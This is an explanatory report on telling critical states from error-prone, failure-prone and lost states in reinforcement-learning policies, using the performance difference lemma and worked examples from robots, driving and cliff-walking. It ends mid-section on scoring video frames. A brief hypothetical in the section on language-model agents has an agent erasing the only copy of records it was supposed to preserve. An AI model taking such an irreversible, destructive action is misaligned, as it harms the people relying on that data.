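# Finding the states where a reinforcement learning policy errs, and telling them from the states where its choice matters

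## Policies, values and three questions about a state

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program so that it collects more reward over time. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation the program may meet. The rule is usually a neural network. Examples include policies that play video games, control robot arms or steer simulated cars, and language models that operate software.

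Even a good policy fails sometimes, and a single run can contain thousands of decisions. An engineer who wants to repair the policy, or a person who has to supervise it, needs to know where to look. They can search for situations where the decision greatly affects the outcome, or for situations where this particular policy tends to decide badly. People easily confuse these two searches, which can find quite different situations.

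### A drive to the station

Driving to the station to catch a train illustrates the basic terms. The state is everything about the present that affects what happens next, including the car's position and speed, the traffic around it, and the minutes left. An action is whatever the driver does next, described either finely, as a turn of the wheel or some pressure on the brake, or coarsely, as the choice of a road. The policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of action a in state s. After each action the car is in a new state and the environment returns a reward, which may be zero. The whole sequence of states and actions from the front door to the platform is a trajectory, or run. The standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the present state contains everything in the past that still matters for the future.

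The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025) gives the usual two reasons for setting it below 1, which are that it keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and that it sets how much future rewards count relative to immediate ones. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The train example is simpler because the drive ends and the driver either catches the train or doesn't. We can therefore set γ = 1 and give a single reward of 1 for catching it, so that the expected return equals the probability of success.

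The rest of this report relies mainly on two functions. The state value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s when following policy π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and then following π. The state value is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action in s.

The superscript is easy to skip over, and it matters. Suppose the road forks. The motorway is quicker, but this driver merges badly and sometimes misses the exit. The back road is slower and hard to get wrong. With invented numbers:

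| Action at the fork | How often this driver takes it | Q^π (this driver continues) | Q* (a perfect driver continues) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 25% | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Back road | 75% | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following an optimal policy afterwards. V*(s) is the largest Q* in the state, here 0.95, whereas this driver's V^π is 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.75. The loss from an action is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), the value it gives up even if every later action is optimal.

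The back road is a mistake compared with perfect play, because it lowers the probability of success by ten points. For this driver, it is the better road by twenty points, because this driver would otherwise go on to bungle the merge. Both statements are true, so an argument about whether a policy "made an error" can continue without resolution if the two sides are using different Qs.

An error is an action that loses more value than a stated tolerance, measured against a named reference. Taking the back road is an error at a tolerance of 0.05 but not at 0.20. An action that differs from the perfect driver's isn't necessarily an error, because several actions can tie for the highest value, as *Learning in complex action spaces without policy gradients* (2024) points out.

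Nobody has Q* for real roads. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares options for a related problem, measuring how much a state matters. Measuring against an optimal policy gives an answer that depends only on the environment, but finding an optimal or near-optimal policy can be intractable. The policy's own values are much easier to get, but in theory they can mislead where the policy is wrong. In practice, people often judge errors against a reference policy, which may be a human expert, an exact solver, a search procedure or a stronger model, and these judgments are only as reliable as the reference.

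### Three questions, four kinds of state

We can use these quantities to ask three questions about any state: whether the choice of action matters there, whether this policy is likely to choose badly there, and whether runs that pass through it usually fail.

A state is critical if the expected outcome depends strongly on which action the policy takes. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard pair of driving examples. On an empty highway, it makes no real difference whether the car holds its speed, slows a little or drifts slightly to one side. But if the car directly in front slams on its brakes, the car behind has to slow down at once. This second state is critical whether or not the policy brakes correctly.

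Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, define criticality in nearly the same way and illustrate it with a driving lesson. The instructor sees an obstacle ahead and tells the learner to watch out, without saying whether to brake or steer, so the learner knows that the choice matters but not which choice is right. They also describe a less clear case. On a straight, empty road almost any action is harmless, but turning the wheel hard puts the car into a wall. That state is critical if one compares the best action with the worst, but hardly critical if one considers how much the outcome varies across all the actions. "Depends strongly" could mean either, so a measure of criticality has to choose between them.

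A state is error-prone for a policy if the policy has a high probability of making an error in it. This probability is the sum of π(a | s) over all actions that reduce value by more than the tolerance. At the fork, with a tolerance of 0.05, it is 75%, so the fork is error-prone for this driver, even though a bad choice there lowers the chance of catching the train by only a tenth. For a different driver at the same fork, the probability might be zero, because whether a state is error-prone depends on the policy as well as the state.

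A state is failure-prone if this policy's runs from it often end in failure, whatever the cause. In the drive to the station, this means a low V^π. If the driver sets out on an icy morning with very little time to spare, most runs miss the train, including many in which the driver does everything right. A low value can come from bad luck, a hard task, earlier damage, or errors the policy will make three junctions later, and V^π alone doesn't distinguish these causes.

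Danger and criticality are different but easy to confuse. Spielberg and Azaria list black ice and dense fog among critical traffic situations. This is often right, since a careless action does more harm on ice than on dry tarmac. But ice also raises the chance of a crash under every action, including careful ones, and that part of the danger doesn't make the choice of action matter more.

A state is lost if no sequence of actions can still succeed from it. The highway simulator that Huang and colleagues used supplies a real example, in a footnote. The simulated car could steer but could not brake, and all the other cars were slower, so it often ended up in situations where a crash was inevitable. Lost states have an odd property. If success is the only thing that earns reward, every action in a lost state has the same Q*, namely zero, so every action has a cost of zero. By the definitions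 above, a policy cannot make an error in a lost state, and the state is not critical either, even though it is as failure-prone as a state can be. Someone watching a recording of the crash will naturally stare at the last second before impact. Whatever went wrong, if anything did, went wrong earlier. (If a slower crash earns more than a fast one, the choice still matters a little. "Lost" is always relative to what counts as success.)

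### Language-model agents are policies too

The same terms apply to a language-model agent, which is a language model that works through a task by issuing commands to other software and reading the output. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), on training agents for software engineering, explains how each term applies. The state is the instruction plus the history of commands and their outputs so far. The policy is the model's mapping from that text to a probability distribution over possible next commands. The next state is the old text with the new command and its output added at the end. The agent receives a single score when the run is over.

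Researchers have to choose how much of a model's output counts as one action. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how training assigns credit to the parts of a run, describes two conventions. An action is a single token (a word or part of a word) for a model that writes one long answer, and a whole turn for an agent. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats a command as one action. The larger unit suits the search for errors because a reviewer can judge a command but can seldom say anything useful about a single token.

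The same four kinds of state occur when an agent has to tidy up a company's database. The moment before it issues a delete command is critical. A point where it habitually re-reads a long file is error-prone if the tolerance is tight enough to count the wasted time. A task that depends on an unreliable server is failure-prone from the first step. Once the agent has erased the only copy of the records it was supposed to preserve, the run is lost, even if the remaining commands look sensible.

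*Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the record of past observations and actions fully defines the state. *From Reasoning to Agentic* treats the environment's own state as only partly observed, which seems closer to the truth. A file the agent never opened may determine whether a command is harmless or destructive. The same command can therefore have different consequences for two agents with identical records, and a command can be the best choice given the record and still ruin the task. Anyone who labels that command an error has to say whether they are judging it by what the agent could have known or by what was on the disk.

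The record can also shrink. In *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), MiniMax's report on its own models, the state is the text in the model's context window, meaning the text the model can see at that step. The program that manages this text counts as part of the environment. If it removes an early instruction, the policy is in a different state, even though nothing in the outside world has changed.

### Where the distinction comes from

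An early version of this distinction appears in *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013), where a trained program can give a fixed number of pieces of advice to another that is still learning. One strategy uses the advice in important states, where the teacher's best and worst action values are far apart, but this wastes advice when the student was about to act correctly anyway. Another strategy therefore requires the student to announce its intended action, and the teacher gives advice only if the state is important and the action differs from its own. This rule checks separately whether the choice matters and whether the learner is getting it wrong. Torrey and Taylor also mention that Clouse had earlier used the same best-minus-worst formula to approximate a learner's confidence, so what the formula measures depends on whose action values go into it.

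Huang and colleagues gave the name "critical states" to states where the choice of action matters. They showed people how a policy behaves in these states so that people could judge how far to trust it. They too separated whether a state is critical from which action is right there. A policy can correctly treat a state as critical and still choose the wrong action, which they counted as a distinct kind of fault.

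The explicit contrast between critical and error-prone states comes from Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), who in *BET* built a readable, tree-shaped copy of a policy and used it to estimate where the policy is likely to err. They write in the abstract that earlier self-explaining models reveal the critical states of an agent's decisions but "cannot pinpoint the error-prone states". However, they don't maintain this distinction throughout the paper. In the introduction, they describe most of an agent's decisions as straightforward, with only a subset "being critical and susceptible to errors", as if the critical states were also the error-prone ones. Elsewhere they call the same regions "sensitive" or refer to "decision risk". They leave a closer study of the error-prone states to future work.

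Other papers use "critical" in different senses. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) stays close to Huang and colleagues' usage and applies the word to states where specific actions are essential for success. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) trains a detector to tell two policies apart. One policy enters a wrong room after picking up a key but still reaches the goal, and the detector marks the states where that policy is suboptimal. The states this paper calls critical are therefore ones where the policy makes minor errors. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) objects that states with a large gap in action value are not all dangerous, so they may be poor guides in a search for failures. It proposes learning from human observers which states are critical.

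In the newest usage, which is narrower still, Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026, *Where Small Mistakes Matter*) call a state critical if a small deviation from the intended action can ruin the task, and "forgiving" if it can't. For a robot arm stacking cubes, the alignment just before the grasp is critical and the long reach towards the cube is forgiving. Their score measures how much a small slip would harm the task at each moment, but not how often the robot slips there.

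## Why the states that matter are not the states where the policy errs

Criticality is how much a wrong action reduces the return, and error-proneness is how often the policy takes one. To compare their effects, we can use the performance difference lemma, which divides a policy's total shortfall exactly among the states it passes through. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) proved the lemma while analysing why learning algorithms get stuck, but it applies equally well to auditing a finished policy.

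### The performance difference lemma

Take a policy π that starts in state s₀, with runs that end after a finite number of steps and no discounting. The return it loses against perfect play is

V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = Σₛ N(s) × e(s) × c(s)

Here N(s) is the expected number of visits to state s in a run of π, e(s) is the probability that π makes an error there, and c(s) is the average cost of the errors it makes there. The equation is exact if the tolerance is zero, because every action with a positive cost then counts as an error.

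The proof follows V* along a run. At step t, V*(sₜ) is the best expected return still available. By definition, Q*(sₜ, aₜ) is the average of the next reward plus the best return available afterwards, rₜ + V*(sₜ₊₁). So, averaged over the runs of π,

cost at step t = V*(sₜ) − rₜ − V*(sₜ₊₁)

When we sum this over all the steps of a run, every V* term between the first and the last cancels, because it appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign. The last is zero because there is no reward left to collect. This leaves V*(s₀) minus the sum of the rewards, and the average of that sum is V^π(s₀). The expected total value lost through the actions in a run therefore equals the return lost, V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀).

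Grouping the steps by state gives the product above, because an average visit to s costs Σₐ π(a | s) × [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)], which is e(s) × c(s). (If the runs have a time limit, the number of steps left has to be part of the state.)

This sum includes only the expected return lost through the choice of actions, not the effects of luck. A traffic jam can lower V* in one run and a row of green lights can raise it in another, but Q* already averages over both.

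Kakade and Langford's own version is more general. It compares any two policies, discounts the rewards, and multiplies all values by 1 − γ. Sun (2021) gives a short proof of the discounted form in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* and leaves the finite one as an exercise.

Error-proneness is e(s). Criticality is related to c(s), but it depends on the costs of all the available actions, while c(s) depends only on the costs of the wrong actions this policy actually takes. On the straight, empty road from the driving lesson, the worst action puts the car into a wall, but c(s) is near zero for a driver whose only fault is drifting slightly to one side.

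Researchers have also studied N(s) separately, in work on "bottleneck" states, which many runs pass through. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* points out that a bottleneck need not be critical, because an agent that takes a wrong action there may be able to go back.

### A robot, a corridor and a narrow door

An invented delivery robot has four actions at every decision, one right and three equally bad. A wrong action has some probability of putting the robot into a breakdown state, from which it can never deliver. Otherwise the robot carries on as if nothing had happened. With perfect play it always delivers, so V* is 1 everywhere except in the breakdown state, where it is 0. A wrong action therefore lowers the expected value by the probability that it causes a breakdown.

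The robot makes 20 decisions in a corridor, then one at the edge of a staircase, one at a narrow door and one when it parks.

| State | Visits in an unbroken run | Probability of an error | Cost of an error | Success lost | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 20 | 0.30 | 0.0005 | 0.0030 | 3.5% |
| Stair edge | 1 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.0009 | 1.1% |
| Narrow door | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.0797 | 94.3% |
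| Parking | 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.0009 | 1.1% |

The losses add up to 0.0845, so the robot succeeds with probability 0.9155. We can check this without the lemma by multiplying the probabilities of getting through each decision:

0.99985²⁰ × 0.9991 × 0.92 × 0.999 = 0.9155

The door's loss is 0.0797, slightly less than 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08, because about 0.4% of runs break down before reaching the door and N(s) includes only actual visits.

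Most of this robot's failures come from errors at the door, although the stair edge is by far the most critical state and the corridor is the most error-prone. Perfect behaviour at the door would raise the success rate from 0.9155 to 0.9951, while perfect behaviour at the stair edge would raise it only to 0.9163. The robot makes about six errors per run, 96% of them in the corridor, but removing all the corridor errors would raise the success rate only to 0.9183.

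The corridor is error-prone in this table only because the tolerance is zero. At a tolerance of 0.001, its wrong actions no longer count as errors, and the door becomes the most error-prone state. The corridor's wrong actions still cause the same loss, but that loss is no longer counted. The uncounted loss over a run is at most the tolerance times the number of steps, which is harmless in a short run but may not be in a run of ten thousand steps.

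The other caution is that the stair edge's small share depends on an error probability of 0.001, which someone has to estimate in a real system. If the robot passes the stairs 100 times without an error, its true error probability could still be as high as 3%, since at that rate about one in twenty sets of 100 passes would be free of errors. At 3%, the expected loss at the stairs would be 0.027 rather than 0.0009. So a state where an error would cause a very large loss may deserve attention even if no one has ever seen the policy err there.

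### Fewer wrong actions, worse policy

One popular way to train a policy treats it as a classifier, a program that predicts a label for each state, in this case the right action. In *Focus of Attention in Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Bulitko and Greiner (2007) showed that the natural measure of a classifier, the fraction of states it labels correctly, can be badly misleading for a policy. They derived the perfect-play form of the lemma for policies that choose between two actions without randomness, so that e(s) is always 0 or 1.

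In one example, a person buys a car and resells it. The buyer chooses a good or a poor engine, then the size, then the colour. A good engine adds 1000 to the resale value, a large body adds 20 and white paint adds 10. There are seven possible decision points: one for the engine, two for the size and four for the colour. A policy that picks the poor engine but is right at the other six points is 86% accurate and earns 30, while one that picks the good engine but is wrong at the other six is 14% accurate and earns 1000.

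The lemma accounts for both results. The best possible earnings are 1030. The accurate policy makes one error, which reduces its earnings by 1000. The inaccurate policy makes six, but four are on branches it never reaches, where N(s) is zero, and the other two reduce its earnings by only 20 and 10. Accuracy still ranks the policies wrongly if we count only the decisions each one faces, because the policy that earns less gets two out of three right and the one that earns more gets one out of three.

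Li and colleagues also proved that there's no limit to this effect. For any error rate above zero, however small, they construct a task in which a policy with that error rate or less loses nearly as much as their upper bound on the loss allows. The task has N states, and one of them is both very valuable and visited almost all the time. The policy is wrong only there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 states, that the valuable one comes up on 99% of steps, and that the right action earns 100 there and 1 elsewhere. The policy is then right in 99.9% of states and collects about 0.01% of the available reward. (The published formula for the policy's loss includes a small extra term for the states where it acts correctly, but the result holds without it.)

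This theorem is somewhat less surprising than it sounds. The policy errs in one state out of a thousand but on 99 steps out of a hundred, so anyone who counted errors in actual runs would notice the problem at once. The car example is better evidence that the consequences of an error matter in their own right.

The remedy is to weight each state during training by its importance, the gap between the optimal values of its two actions. Li's 2004 master's thesis, *Focus of Attention in Reinforcement Learning*, which has the same title as the later paper, tested this on artificial grids. The task is to cross a grid from left to right, moving diagonally up or down at each step, while avoiding penalties scattered over the cells. Li trained two identical neural networks on a sample of states with known optimal actions, presenting every state equally often to the first and in proportion to its importance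 to the second. The second network's policy improved substantially faster, especially early in training, and its results varied less.

In a second experiment, the learner didn't know the optimal values and had to estimate them from simulated runs of its current policy, over ten rounds of improvement. Weighting by importance raised the policy's value by an average of 10–20% in rounds two to five across 50 repetitions, though it didn't help in every repetition. The two methods had similar plain error rates, so the weighted learner's advantage came from which errors it made.

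Li found the same gap between accuracy and performance in programs that estimate values instead of actions. On one version of the grid, the value estimates became steadily more accurate during training while the policy based on them became worse. In a system for interpreting aerial photographs of forests, a technique that made the value estimates more accurate sometimes made the resulting decisions worse.

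These tests are small, and the controlled ones use two actions and simple grids. The weighting also leaves out N(s), because the states the finished policy will visit aren't known in advance. Li and colleagues replace N(s) with an upper bound that is the same for every state, so their method focuses on states where errors lose a lot of reward, even if the policy will hardly ever reach them.

### What training does to each kind of error

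The robot's numbers were invented, but there are reasons to expect a trained policy to look something like that. Many training methods adjust the policy along the gradient of its expected return, which is the direction in which small changes raise the return fastest. Kakade and Langford give the formula:

gradient = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) × Q^π(s, a)

Here d(s) is how often the policy visits s, with later visits discounted, and ∇π(a | s) is how the probability of action a changes as the policy's parameters change. The action probabilities in a state sum to 1, so their changes sum to 0. If all the actions in a state have the same value, multiplying each change by that value still gives a sum of 0, and the state contributes nothing to the gradient.

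Training therefore puts almost no pressure on the policy to correct harmless errors. Suppose the robot begins training by choosing among its four actions at random. If we ignore later mistakes, its single visit to the stair edge pushes the policy towards the right action 90 times as strongly as all 20 corridor visits together (0.90 compared with 20 × 0.0005 = 0.01).

Noise makes the difference larger in practice. Each run ends in either success or failure, so the robot needs many runs to detect a 0.0005 drop in its success rate. With a success rate of around 90%, it would need about 360,000 runs for each action before the random variation in the measured rate was as small as that drop, whereas it can learn to avoid falling on the stairs from a handful of falls.

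This only works for errors that lose a lot of reward in states the policy visits often enough. Because of the factor d(s), a rarely visited state also contributes little to the gradient, even if the choice there matters a great deal. Kakade and Langford illustrate this with a task with two states, i and j. The policy initially spends 80% of its time in i and 20% in j. As it learns to stay in i, it visits j less, so it learns more slowly in j, and the fraction of time it spends there falls as low as one in ten million. The average reward stays almost flat for a very long time, because improving it requires learning in j, which the policy almost never visits.

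They also describe a row of 50 states with the goal at one end, where two of the three actions move the agent away from the goal. An agent that acts at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps on average to first reach the goal, and until then it has no useful information about which action is better. Both worked examples use tiny tasks, so they show that training can leave important states unlearned, but not how often this happens.

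Rare dangers are a practical problem for the same reason. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) gives the example of a dog jumping in front of a self-driving car. The paper assumes that such events come from a long-tailed distribution, in which some recur fairly often and others will probably never happen again. A policy may have had almost no practice with an event like this. By the lemma, the event still accounts for a small share of the average loss if N(s) is small enough, but that share grows in proportion if the car moves to a neighbourhood with more dogs.

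Imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's actions, does not even tend to correct serious errors first. Ciftci and colleagues note that the usual training objective weights every state in the demonstrations equally. A deviation of a given size therefore counts the same in the middle of an empty room as at the edge of a staircase.

Physical imprecision, by contrast, makes critical states more error-prone. Suppose the robot steers continuously instead of choosing among four actions, and its position varies around the intended line with a standard deviation of 2 cm. At a door with 2.5 cm to spare on each side, it hits the frame about one time in five. In a corridor with 50 cm to spare, it almost never touches the wall. The policy is equally imprecise in both places, but it errs more at the door because so few positions are acceptable there, which is also why the choice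 of position matters there.

We should therefore expect many states to be both critical and error-prone in tasks such as grasping, inserting a part or passing through a gap, but we have to measure the overlap for any particular robot policy. The overlap should be smaller when the right choice is easy to recognise and carry out, as with stopping at the top of a staircase, which is critical but not difficult.

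### The cliff and the choice of yardstick

So far we have measured every loss against perfect play. A standard textbook exercise called cliff-walking shows what changes when we measure against something else. A walker must get from the bottom left corner of a grid to the bottom right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. The walker loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, which ends the run in the version used here. The shortest path runs along the edge of the cliff, and a path one row further back takes two more steps.

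A walker that never slips should take the edge path. Suppose instead that each step has a 2.5% chance of moving the walker one cell towards the cliff rather than where it intended. The edge path has ten steps beside the drop, so the walker falls in about 22% of runs. On the longer path, further back, it can step away again after a single slip, and it falls in less than 1% of runs. The longer path is better for this walker by roughly 18 points.

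As at the fork in the road, which path is the error depends on which Q is used. Under Q*, the detour is worse by 2 because it wastes two steps, while under Q^π the edge path is worse, and by much more than 2. The edge path is the better choice only when the chance of a slip is below about one in 500.

The lemma is correct for both walkers, but it's easy to misuse. Measured against perfect play, the walker on the longer path makes an error that the walker on the edge doesn't. Correcting this error without fixing the slips would make the walker's results far worse, because it would send the walker past ten cells where a slip is fatal. N(s) would rise in exactly the states where errors do the most harm. The harm an error does, measured against perfect play, can therefore be very different from what we would gain by correcting it in a policy that stays imperfect.

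Whether the edge path is an error also depends on what causes the slips. If the ground is icy, the slips are part of the environment, so even a perfect walker slips. Q* then takes the ice into account, and the edge path is an error. If the slips come from the policy itself, for example because it still explores by picking random actions, Q* is calculated as if they stop. An engineer who can eliminate these slips should judge the route by Q*, but one who can't would do better to compare the walker with the best policy that slips equally often.

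The driver at the fork shows how much the choice of measure can change which states are blamed for a loss. The perfect driver catches the train with probability 0.95 and this driver with probability 0.75, so the loss is 0.20. Measured by Q*, the fork accounts for 0.075 of it, because the driver takes the back road 75% of the time and doing so lowers the probability of catching the train by 0.10. Mistakes made later on the two roads account for the other 0.125.

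The lemma also works in reverse, with the perfect driver's route and this driver's values. The perfect driver takes the motorway, which would lower this driver's chance of success from 0.75 to 0.60, so the fork contributes −0.15. Driving the motorway perfectly then raises the chance from 0.60 to 0.95, which contributes 0.35. The total is again 0.20, but now all of the gain lies on the motorway, which this driver takes only a quarter of the time. Kakade and Langford call this a "measure mismatch". Small training steps improve a policy with states weighted by how often it visits them now, while its distance from the optimum depends on the states an optimal policy would visit.

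Shperberg and colleagues accept that any suboptimal action can count as a mistake, but they argue that repeating mild mistakes, such as accelerating a car a little too slowly, can be useful while a policy is learning. They also note that deciding in general whether an action is suboptimal is equivalent to learning an optimal policy. They therefore divide actions only into safe and catastrophic, store every catastrophic action with the state in which the agent took it, and forbid the agent to repeat it.

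Even this simple division is hard to apply, because the action that makes an accident unavoidable may come many steps before it. Their method assumes that the agent learns immediately after each action whether it was catastrophic. They defend this strong assumption by suggesting that engineers could run a simulator backwards from the accident, or that experts could investigate the cause afterwards, as they already do for plane crashes.

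## How to score how much the choice of action matters

At the delivery robot's stair edge, the right action keeps the chance of success at 1, and each of the three wrong actions cuts it to 0.1. At the narrow door, the wrong actions cut it only to 0.6. A measure of criticality turns the values of a state's actions into one number. This is easy when we know the values, so most of the difficulty is in getting them.

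### Comparing the action values

Torrey and Taylor subtracted the worst value from the best, which gives 0.90 at the stair edge and 0.40 at the door. Because this uses only two actions, a single disastrous one is enough to give even the straight, empty road a high score. Huang and colleagues compare the best action with the average instead:

maxₐ Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q(s, a)

Here |A| is the number of available actions. The score is the return an agent gives up, on average, by acting at random for one step instead of taking the best action. At the stair edge the average value is (1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.325, so the score is 0.675. At the door it is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. Huang and colleagues call a state critical if its score exceeds a threshold that the user chooses.

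*Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* starts from how much the return varies between runs. Some of that variation comes from the choice of action in the present state, and the rest comes from everything that happens later. Fixing the action removes the variation due to the choice, and the size of this reduction is the score. It equals the variance of the action values:

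SI(s) = (1/|A|) Σₐ [Q^π(s, a) − Q̄(s)]²

SI stands for "state importance", and Q̄(s) is the unweighted average of the action values. The stair edge scores about 0.152 and the door 0.03.

Both measures rank the stair edge first, but the variance squares the differences, so the stair edge scores five times as high as the door instead of a little over twice as high. The variance also gives the same score to two very different situations. Suppose each of four actions is certain to succeed or certain to fail. The variance is 0.1875 whether only one action succeeds or only one fails. Best minus average gives 0.75 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, and that difference seems closer to what most people mean by a state where the choice matters.

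The scores also depend on how an engineer lists the actions. If we add a dozen more ways of hitting the door frame, the best-minus-average score at the door rises towards 0.40, although nothing about the door has changed. Huang and colleagues divided the range of a steering control into 200 equal steps, and *Identifying Critical States* drew 1,000 random actions for a simulated walking robot. A language-model agent has no comparable list. Almost every random string of characters is a useless command, so an equal-weight average would make nearly every state look critical. Comparing a handful of plausible commands would make more sense.

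*Identifying Critical States* counts the 10% of states with the highest scores as critical, so it finds critical states even in a task that has none. In a small maze with a single gap in a wall of cliffs, the gap got the highest score. In Breakout, a video game in which a paddle keeps a ball in play, states scored highly when the paddle still had to reach the ball, but not once the paddle was certain to hit it.

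The same paper used the scores to speed up training. The learner took its best-known action 95% of the time in critical states and explored more in other states. In the maze, the median number of steps needed to learn the shortest path fell from 22,815 to 6,450, over 100 runs of each method with about the same total exploration. Learning also improved in Breakout and in the walking task. But there, changing the share of critical states from 5% to 50% made no significant difference, so the improvement is little evidence that the threshold was in the right place.

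### Bringing in the policy's own probabilities

Some policies come without action values. For these, Huang and colleagues offer a measure that needs only the policy's action probabilities, the entropy:

H(s) = −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

The policy's entropy in a state is zero if it always picks the same action there and highest if it picks all actions equally often. A state counts as critical if this entropy is below a threshold.

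This works only if the policy acts randomly where the choice doesn't matter. Ordinary training can produce a policy that is almost deterministic everywhere, so every state would count as critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used maximum-entropy training, which adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, so that the policy acts predictably only where randomness would reduce its return. But they still found the action values more reliable, because a policy can sometimes earn the bonus without varying its behaviour. For example, if a simulator treats every steering command above the maximum as the maximum, the policy can spread its probability over many commands that all turn the wheel equally far.

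Spielberg and Azaria suggest keeping the variance but weighting each action by how often the policy takes it:

Σₐ π(a | s) × [Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)]²

They argue that which states count as critical should depend on the player. A chance at a three-point shot matters less to a novice basketball player, who will probably miss, than to a professional. They did not test this idea.

These measures behave differently in the robot example. The table is based on the values under perfect play and the assumption that, when the robot errs, it is equally likely to take each of the three wrong actions.

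| State | Probability of an error | Best minus average | Variance | Weighted variance | Entropy (low = critical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stair edge | 0.001 | 0.675 | 0.152 | 0.0008 | 0.009 |
| Narrow door | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.0256 | 0.72 |
| Parking | 0.02 | 0.0375 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 | 0.12 |
| Corridor | 0.30 | 0.0004 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.94 |

Entropy ranks parking as more critical than the door, although an error at the door is eight times as bad. The door has high entropy because the robot chooses the wrong action on a fifth of its visits. Selecting states with low entropy therefore finds those where the choice matters *and* the policy consistently picks one action, but misses critical states where the policy still varies its action.

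The weighted variance is about 30 times higher at the door than at the stair edge, because the robot almost never errs at the stairs. But it isn't a reliable combined measure of criticality and error-proneness, because it fails for the worst policies. If the robot took the same wrong action at the door every time, the weighted variance would be zero, although the plain variance would still be 0.03.

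### When the action values are wrong

In practice, the values usually come from the policy's own training instead of perfect play. The robot's best-minus-average score at the stair edge then falls slightly, from 0.675 to about 0.62, because a robot that gets past the stairs may still break down at the door. In other cases the difference is much larger.

*The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (Spielberg and Azaria, 2019) describes criticality as proportional to the variance of Q*, the action values under optimal play, and relies on a human trainer to supply it as a number between 0 and 1. Spielberg and Azaria later dropped the reference to optimal play because people often don't know what optimal play is.

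A test in Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, compared a human's scores for how much the choice of action matters with learned ones. The human's scores came from a hand-written rule that gives 0 while the ball moves away from the agent and rises to 1 as it approaches. The learned score is the variance of the learned action values, divided by the largest variance encountered. Either score determines how many steps ahead the learner looks when it updates its estimates. With the hand-written rule, the learner matched the game's built-in opponent after about 3,500 games, roughly twice as fast as a standard method. With the learned score, it did only slightly better than a simple baseline that waits for the final result. The learned scores also rose as the ball approached, but they differed less between states than the human's did. These results are averages over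 only five simulations, and Pong is unusually easy to write a rule for. In most tasks, someone would have to rate the states one by one, or rate a sample and train a model on the ratings.

The main weakness of learned values is that they can miss a critical state completely. Huang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has not learned that stopping at a red light matters. The car estimates about the same value for braking and for driving on, so the state scores near zero and is left off the list of critical states. Huang and colleagues call this a false-negative critical state, and the car is also quite likely to do the wrong thing there.

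More accurate estimates would only partly solve the problem. Suppose the robot always falls down a second staircase at the end of its route. Its exact Q^π is zero for every action before that point, so the narrow door doesn't matter for this robot. The door becomes critical again once an engineer fixes the second staircase.

Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a policy's values can also get worse during training. They trained agents in a continuous version of the cliff maze, where the gap is so narrow that any step up or down inside it is fatal, and measured the variance of the action values every 100 episodes. They used two schedules for random exploration, one that reduced it steadily and one that reduced it only when the average reward beat its previous best.

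With the steady schedule, the gap first stood out clearly on a map of the scores and later faded, although the agents' rewards held up. With the adaptive schedule it stayed visible. A step up or down in the gap was as fatal at the end of training as at the beginning, so the fading must come from the estimates. (The published maps show one of the five agents trained with each schedule.)

In a highway simulator, agents on the steady schedule showed the same pattern in all four dangerous traffic situations the researchers constructed. The scores rose until about episode 1,000 and then declined, even as the reward kept improving. The adaptive schedule prevented the decline in three of the situations.

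Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues attribute the difference to more varied experience in critical states, but their own data make this explanation hard to accept as it stands. Both groups of maze agents passed through the gap about equally often, and the agents that forgot the danger had tried the fatal actions more often than the other agents. The cause is still unresolved. The practical problem is that a well-trained policy seldom takes bad actions and may therefore have poor estimates of their consequences. The researchers also warn of the opposite error, where a high variance may reflect uncertain estimates instead of real differences between the actions.

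### Scoring the frames of a recording

*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* introduces the Deep State Identifier, which needs only videos of past runs and their returns, not action values. It trains one neural network to predict the return from the frames, and a second network, the detector, to give every frame a weight between 0 and 1. Training pushes the detector towards a small total weight, but the weighted frames must still be enough to predict the return, and the remaining frames must be useless for predicting it.

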